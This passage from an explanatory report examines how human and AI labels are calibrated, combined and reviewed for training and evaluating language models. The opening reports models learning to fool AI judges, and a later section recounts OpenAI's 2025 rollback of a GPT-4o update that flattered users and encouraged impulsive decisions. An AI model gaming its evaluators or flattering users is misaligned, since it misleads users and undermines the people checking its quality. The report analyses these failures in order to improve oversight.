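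The evidence that models learn to fool AI judges is firmer. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that favored phrases that introduce reasoning. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:", which a person would notice immediately. Another model, trained against judges that reason before deciding, learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to measure quality. It beat its opponents in 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. A person comparing fluent stories might not notice anything wrong.

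### The 2025 sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment that did not isolate the effect of each change.

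Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they had not been told to look for sycophancy and several were more concerned about its tone. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI decided that these results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

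The user trial was weak evidence against the testers' objection because it measured much the same thing the new reward had encouraged. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval should do well in a test of their approval. The testers were few and their objection was vague, but they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will block a release because of such concerns even when the user trials look good.

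### From a calibration set to every label

An AI judge can pass on a reviewer's errors without training on any human labels. A team often uses its human-labelled calibration set to choose the judge's instructions or pass mark, and whatever it chooses then applies to every answer. The following invented case shows how a few errors can change the choice:

1. A judge scores 200 answers from 1 to 5, and the team must decide whether a score of 3 is a pass.
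2. Thirty answers get a 3. Ten of them are right and 20 are wrong, so the pass mark should be 4.
3. Reviewers mistakenly approve eight of the 20 wrong answers because they sound confident. The labels now show 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones.
4. Passing the 3s now agrees better with the labels, so the team sets the pass mark at 3.
5. The judge scores two million training answers. If the proportions stay the same, 300,000 of them get a 3, and 200,000 of those are wrong answers that earn a reward.

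The reviewers made eight mistakes in 200 labels, an error rate of 4%. If their mistakes had been random, only about one would have fallen among the 30 answers that mattered, and the pass mark would have stayed at 4. The proportions would probably change, because training would make confident wrong answers more common.

Errors can enter through the judge's instructions too. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 to find correct answers among the supposedly wrong ones. They inspected 100 of its decisions, added the kinds of error they found to its instructions, and repeated this with a new sample. They found no errors in the last sample of 100 and concluded that the true rate is below 3%. A rate just under 3% would still mean about 380 errors in their dataset of 12,769 problems. If they had misunderstood one kind of problem, they could have written that misunderstanding into the instructions and then missed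 the resulting errors in the next sample.

How accurate a judge must be is uncertain, but Gupta and Joshi report one study in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less made the trained model worse, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Errors in the calibration set could make a judge in the first group look accurate enough to use. If reviewers made the same mistakes as the judge on 10% of the items and labeled the rest correctly, a judge that was right 81% of the time would agree with 91% of their labels.

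A more accurate judge can't fix a bad rubric. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained on medical rubrics exploited a weak judge's errors. Of the criteria that the judge newly counted as satisfied, the share it counted wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge prevented that rise, but when judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

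Errors in a dataset can also last a long time. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

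## How should a limited budget of human review be spent?

A few wrong labels in a calibration set can affect millions of rewards, while thousands of careful corrections elsewhere may change very little. A team limited to 1,000 human judgments therefore has to choose where to use them. It can collect several opinions on each item or label more items, and its best people can check labels or help produce them.

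### Several raters on the same item

Majority voting improves accuracy quickly if raters make unrelated mistakes. When each rater is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time with three raters (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25) and 90% with five. But in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, voting with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. The paper's appendix reports 84.7%, which is still well below 90%.

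The scoring rules explain some of the gap, since the researchers counted every tied vote as a verdict of "Inaccurate". Most of it probably comes from sentences that mislead many people in the same way. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on 70% of the items, but only 40% of the time on the other 30%, which contain something misleading. Individual accuracy is still 75%, but voting helps much less:

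| Raters per item | All items equally hard | Some items misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 78.9% |
| 7 | 92.9% | 78.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 70.0% |

Extra votes make ordinary items almost certain to be judged correctly and misleading items almost certain to be judged incorrectly. Beyond five raters, the accuracy lost on misleading items outweighs the accuracy gained on ordinary ones.

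*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures this effect among AI judges. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect, described earlier, gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The errors of nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one. With the same correlation, five judges would be worth 1.95 votes, and no number of judges could be worth more than 2.56.

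The correlation among human raters may be lower, but shared sources of advice raise it. For example, Liu and colleagues report that the Skywork annotators could consult models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet while they worked. Two annotators who consult the same model may provide little more than one independent opinion.

Agreement between coders helps show which labels need another look. Harris reports that in the US study of death certificates, the majority code was right 98.5% of the time when all three coders agreed, but just under 80% of the time when only two did. A third opinion is therefore most useful when the first two differ. Using a third coder only in those cases meant adding one for about 7% of the records, an average of 2.07 codings per record instead of three.

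However, unanimous codes were so common that they contained many of the errors. Out of 1,000 codes with a majority, roughly 910 were unanimous, and about 14 of those were wrong. The other 90 were split, and about 18 of those were wrong. A team that rechecked only the split votes would miss more than two-fifths of the errors.

A majority vote can also mark the most careful person wrong. Lyberg repeats an example from medical coding in which one instruction assigns code 111 to a diagnosis, and a later one changes it to 123 if a second diagnosis also appears. Two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote a colleague who read both, and the office will record the colleague's correct code as an error. US health officials tested whether poor coders harmed good coders' results in this way and found no overall effect, so such cases may be uncommon.

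### More items or more opinions?

Repeated labels also use up judgments that could have gone to new items. As described earlier, random errors in 20% of labels mean that a team needs about 2.8 times as many labels to tell apart two answers of nearly equal quality. By the same calculation, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of a perfect one. For raters who are right 75% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, 1,000 judgments could provide:

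| How the team uses 1,000 judgments | Accuracy of each label | Equivalent number of perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, one rater each | 75% | 250 |
| 333 pairs, three raters each | 84% | 157 |
| 200 pairs, five raters each | 90% | 126 |

Labelling each pair once is best for training if the team has plenty of unlabelled pairs. Gold labels warrant more than one review, because the team reuses each one many times and a single mistake matters more.

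*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports spreading labels widely. It used three datasets of emotions in conversation to test how well a few people's votes predict the rest of a panel's. A second extra vote on an item improved the predictions only 32 to 38% as much as the first extra vote did. Spreading a fixed budget evenly did better than concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was significant in 14. According to the paper, this may not hold for every project.

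Comparing two models on a subjective question can require many more opinions per item. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* shows two texts with the same majority label but a much more lopsided vote on one of them. A team that keeps only the majority label loses this difference. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*, using simulations based on real datasets about toxic language, offensiveness and chatbot safety. According to The Decoder, they found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few for a comparison another team could reproduce.

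Even those simulations may have understated how many raters each item needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took into account that the same rater behaves similarly across items. For one measure of error, the best number of raters per item then rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot-safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. At those numbers, 1,000 judgments would cover only 10 chatbot-safety items or 50 toxicity items.

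### Should the best people label or check?

In Lyberg's example, the better coders make half as many errors as the others. If they do the original coding, 5% of codes end up wrong, compared with 10% if they do the checking. The result depends on both groups catching the same share of errors. If the weaker group catches 50%, the better coders would be more useful as checkers only if they caught more than 75%. Lyberg calls the catch rate "rather stable", but in the 1965 census it was lower for a hard category than for an easy one. That comparison doesn't show whether skilled checkers catch more than less skilled ones. On work that takes specialist knowledge, skilled checkers could plausibly catch more than 75%.

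When an AI model does the labeling, experts can spend their time either checking its labels or improving its instructions. Suppose the model gets 10% of a million labels wrong, and the experts have time to check 30,000. They will see about 3,000 errors and, if they catch half, correct 1,500. Better instructions that lowered the model's error rate from 10% to 9.85% would remove as many. Because better instructions affect every label, even a small improvement can remove more errors than a large amount of checking.

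Improving the judge may reduce the final error rate less than it seems if people keep reviewing its labels. Suppose the judge gets 10% of labels wrong. Half of these errors are easy ones, which reviewers catch 80% of the time, and half are hard ones, which they catch 20% of the time. Reviewing every label lowers the error rate to 5%. If new instructions then eliminate all the easy errors, the judge's own error rate falls to 5%, but reviewers catch only a fifth of the remaining errors, so the final rate is 4%. Experts may help more by working on the errors that ordinary reviewers miss, though they also need to check some labels to find out what those errors are.

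At Duolingo, the detailed rules that experts wrote for labelling speakers now guide both human annotators and AI models. Gao and colleagues report that labelling that once took about two weeks now takes about three hours. Removing the rules from GPT-4.1's prompt lowered its F1 score for identifying meat-eaters from 85.7% to 51.7%. But when deciding whether a text was serious, three models did slightly better without the rules. The test also favoured the rules, because people had used them to set the correct labels.

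### Estimating who is reliable

Instead of counting every vote equally, a team can give more weight to reliable raters. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and it needs no gold labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), which introduced a collection of videos labelled for viewers' engagement, describes the procedure in steps like these:

1. Use the raters' votes to estimate the most likely correct label for each item.
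2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing that rater's labels with these estimates.
3. Work out the most likely labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

One good rater can outweigh two poor ones. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, while two who are right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds for A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so A has an 80% chance of being correct. The full method also records what kinds of mistakes each rater makes. If a rater often calls bad answers good but rarely calls good answers bad, their "bad" ratings are more believable than their "good" ones.

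*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining labels from simulated raters, with three labels per item. When the raters included five experts and seven mediocre raters, majority vote recovered 85.4% of the correct labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7%. In another simulation, where raters' error rates depended on the correct label, majority vote recovered 79.4% and Dawid-Skene 88.1%. Giving each rater a single overall weight did no better than majority vote in either simulation.

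*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of estimate to train language models. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates each annotator's reliability and the most likely verdict on each pair of answers (A, B or a tie). It then drops the ties and gives the remaining pairs more influence on training when reliable annotators agree. With the standard settings, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, while a 3–2 split between equally reliable annotators gets 0.51.

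The table shows how well Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, did after training on the MultiPref dataset. The scores are win rates against older GPT-4 models on two automatic benchmarks, and those for AlpacaEval 2 include a correction for length:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
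| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. Across two datasets, two models and three training methods, scores rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had failed. On the HelpSteer2 data, one method reduced Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the score was 26.1%, still lower than without any training on the data.

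It is less clear that RGPO works by finding unreliable people. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label listed for every pair as the work of one annotator, the second as the work of another, and so on. The method also classed more pairs as ties, which raised the share it discarded from about 12% to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Dropping more disputed pairs may account for part of the improvement. Many of the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. The tests covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

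A more serious weakness of both Dawid-Skene and RGPO is that raters who make the same mistakes appear reliable because they agree with each other. This happens in Dawid-Skene because the model assumes that raters' answers are independent once the correct label is known, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains.

Suppose three of five raters always choose the longer answer and the other two always choose the better one. If the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, the majority is right half of the time. The method starts from the majority's labels, so the three careless raters appear to be right every time and the two careful ones appear to be guessing. It then ignores the careful raters and reports the majority's labels with high confidence, including the wrong ones. The same could happen when most reviewers copy an AI label and a few check it properly.

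Items with known answers can reveal a mistake that reviewers share. Lyberg describes how statistical offices tested coders on a "master set" of such items, and deliberately inserted errors can test reviewers in the same way. The known answers must come from people who don't share the mistake.

### Random audits and disputed items

Looking for errors where two sources disagree is usually more productive than looking at random. Suppose 500 of 10,000 AI labels are wrong. A second model disputes 1,000 of the labels, including 300 of the wrong ones. If reviewers make no mistakes, they could use 1,000 checks in these ways:

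| Labels reviewed | Errors corrected | Estimated error rate before review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | about 50 | 5%, plus or minus 1.4 points |
| All 1,000 disputed labels | 300 | No estimate for the whole batch |
| 700 disputed and 300 undisputed, chosen at random | about 217 | 5%, plus or minus 1.5 points |

Reviewing only the disputed labels corrects the most errors, but the team learns nothing about the 200 errors among the other 9,000 labels. It can't apply the 30% error rate it found to the whole set, because disputed labels are worse than average, and it can't assume that the undisputed labels are all correct. The mixed review corrects over four times as many errors as the random audit and estimates the overall error rate almost as precisely. The team calculates that estimate by weighting each group's error rate by its share of the labels: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.2% = 5%.

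Xu and colleagues compared targeted and random review using the same number of human labels. On HH-RLHF, they used human labels for 6% of the pairs and GPT-4o's labels as the starting point for the rest. A model trained with human labels for randomly chosen pairs won 52.5% of comparisons with an earlier version of itself, while one trained with human labels for targeted pairs won 58.1%. Training on GPT-4o's labels alone gave 49.2%, and training on human labels for every pair gave 55.7%. The human labels came from the existing dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether new reviewers would label the difficult pairs correctly.

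Besides choosing which items humans should review, Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many pairs with doubtful AI labels. In a test on HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds with these two steps, but only to 75.8% without them. A few hundred corrections can have little effect if the training data still contains thousands of uncorrected labels that contradict them.

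A set made up mostly of disputed items is also a misleading test of an AI judge. Gao and colleagues selected about two disputed items for every undisputed one and had people label them again. On this set, four models had F1 scores between 38.5% and 43.9% for recognizing a child speaker. On a fuller test set, scores for this label exceeded 70%, although most of that set still had its old, less reliable labels.

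A team can estimate the overall error rate only if every item has some chance of being reviewed. Harris describes a plan in which checkers would have worked through a batch in order and stopped once they had seen enough to accept or reject it. Records near the end might have had no chance of being checked, so the office drew each stage of the sample from the entire batch. Likewise, a team that never reviews labels on which its AI judges agree can't estimate how often the judges are all wrong.

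### Dividing items between people and AI

In its 1978 survey of household spending, Statistics Sweden split the coding of purchases between a computer and people. The computer looked up each purchase in a dictionary and coded 65% of them, with an error rate below 1%. People coded the rest. A less accurate dictionary could have raised the computer's share by an estimated 10 to 15 percentage points, but the office chose not to use it. The system was only 2 to 5% cheaper than manual coding, partly because people still had to prepare the data for the computer.

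In 2024, Miranda and colleagues proposed a router that sends each item to either a person or an AI for a preference label. It predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then chooses the mixture with the best predicted performance. This accounts for how useful a human label would be for training, as well as how likely the AI is to be wrong. But the choice depends on the benchmark used to measure performance, so people may review few of the items that the benchmark doesn't cover.

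*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that labels products for an online shop. It uses a quick AI answer when that is likely to be enough, a longer reasoning process when that should help, and human review when neither seems reliable. The system treats the human decision as correct, although the paper acknowledges that people can disagree or be inconsistent. A router built this way can't detect when people are less accurate than the AI on some of the items it sends them.

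A router may also serve some people better than others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider an AI that predicts many individuals' preferences from their profiles, with a limited number of real answers to correct it. Their method compares a small model's prediction with the average prediction of three stronger models, and estimates the small model's squared error:

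expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Here p is the small model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers answer A, and μ is the average of the stronger models' estimates. If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.3, the expected error is 0.57. If both are 0.9, it is 0.09, so the method would send the first case to a person.

Ding and colleagues give extra weight to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly and to any group the developer wants to prioritize. They prove that choosing questions only to improve average accuracy can leave one group poorly served, even when the budget could have met every group's needs. In their main tests of trained models, real answers to 20% of the questions closed 75 to 86% of the gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on real answers alone.

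Those tests used profiles with artificially generated preferences, so the 75 to 86% may not apply to human raters, who sometimes contradict themselves. Also, if all the models make the same wrong prediction about someone based on a stereotype, the expected error will look small and the method may never query that person.

### People write the criteria and AI applies them

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes using people's time to decide what a good answer should contain. Dietz argues that people who correct AI verdicts tend to approve them, while people who give a long answer a single score without help are inconsistent and miss details. In the proposed system, experts write short criteria called nuggets, and an AI model searches each answer for them:

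1. An expert reads sample answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote them, and highlights or notes important information.
2. The expert marks each point as something an answer must have, should have or avoid.
3. The AI turns the expert's notes into a clearly worded question, which the expert can edit.
4. The AI shows which answers match the question, so that the expert can make it broader or narrower.
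5. The AI grades every answer against the finished list, and the expert checks the resulting ranking of systems.

In a note about avocado farming in Mexico, one expert wrote "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity", and the AI turned it into a question about how growing demand for avocados had contributed to crime and problems for law enforcement. The AI can't add its own criteria, and anyone who disputes a score can trace it to a particular nugget and the passage that matched it.

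Researchers have used nuggets to evaluate search systems for about two decades, but at first people matched them to answers by hand, which was slow. If an expert writes 20 nuggets for a question and 500 answers need grading, the AI makes 10,000 matching decisions. A person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 83 hours.

Dietz presents a working prototype but no experiment showing that its users write better criteria or produce more accurate scores. Earlier studies give some indirect support. The policy experts who began without GPT-4's list of topics found several that GPT-4 had missed. Human raters of professional tasks agreed 99.8% of the time when they had explicit pass-or-fail criteria, though this agreement doesn't show that the criteria were worth having.

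Experts who start from AI answers may also overlook information that every answer omits. Random order and hidden system names reduce favouritism, as Dietz notes, but they don't supply the missing information. Some anchoring could return when the expert is asked to approve the AI's rewording. In the final check, the expert can change the weights of the nuggets after seeing the ranking. Someone who adjusts them until the ranking looks right may reproduce an earlier opinion of the systems.

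The time experts spend writing criteria is reasonable when many answers share one set, as in a benchmark, but training uses far more prompts. If an expert spent an hour on each of the 13,000 prompts in the rubric experiment by Weng and colleagues, the work would take more than six years full-time. Experts could instead write one list of criteria for each type of prompt, but a list that suits thousands of different questions has to be vaguer, which leaves more of the judgment to the AI.
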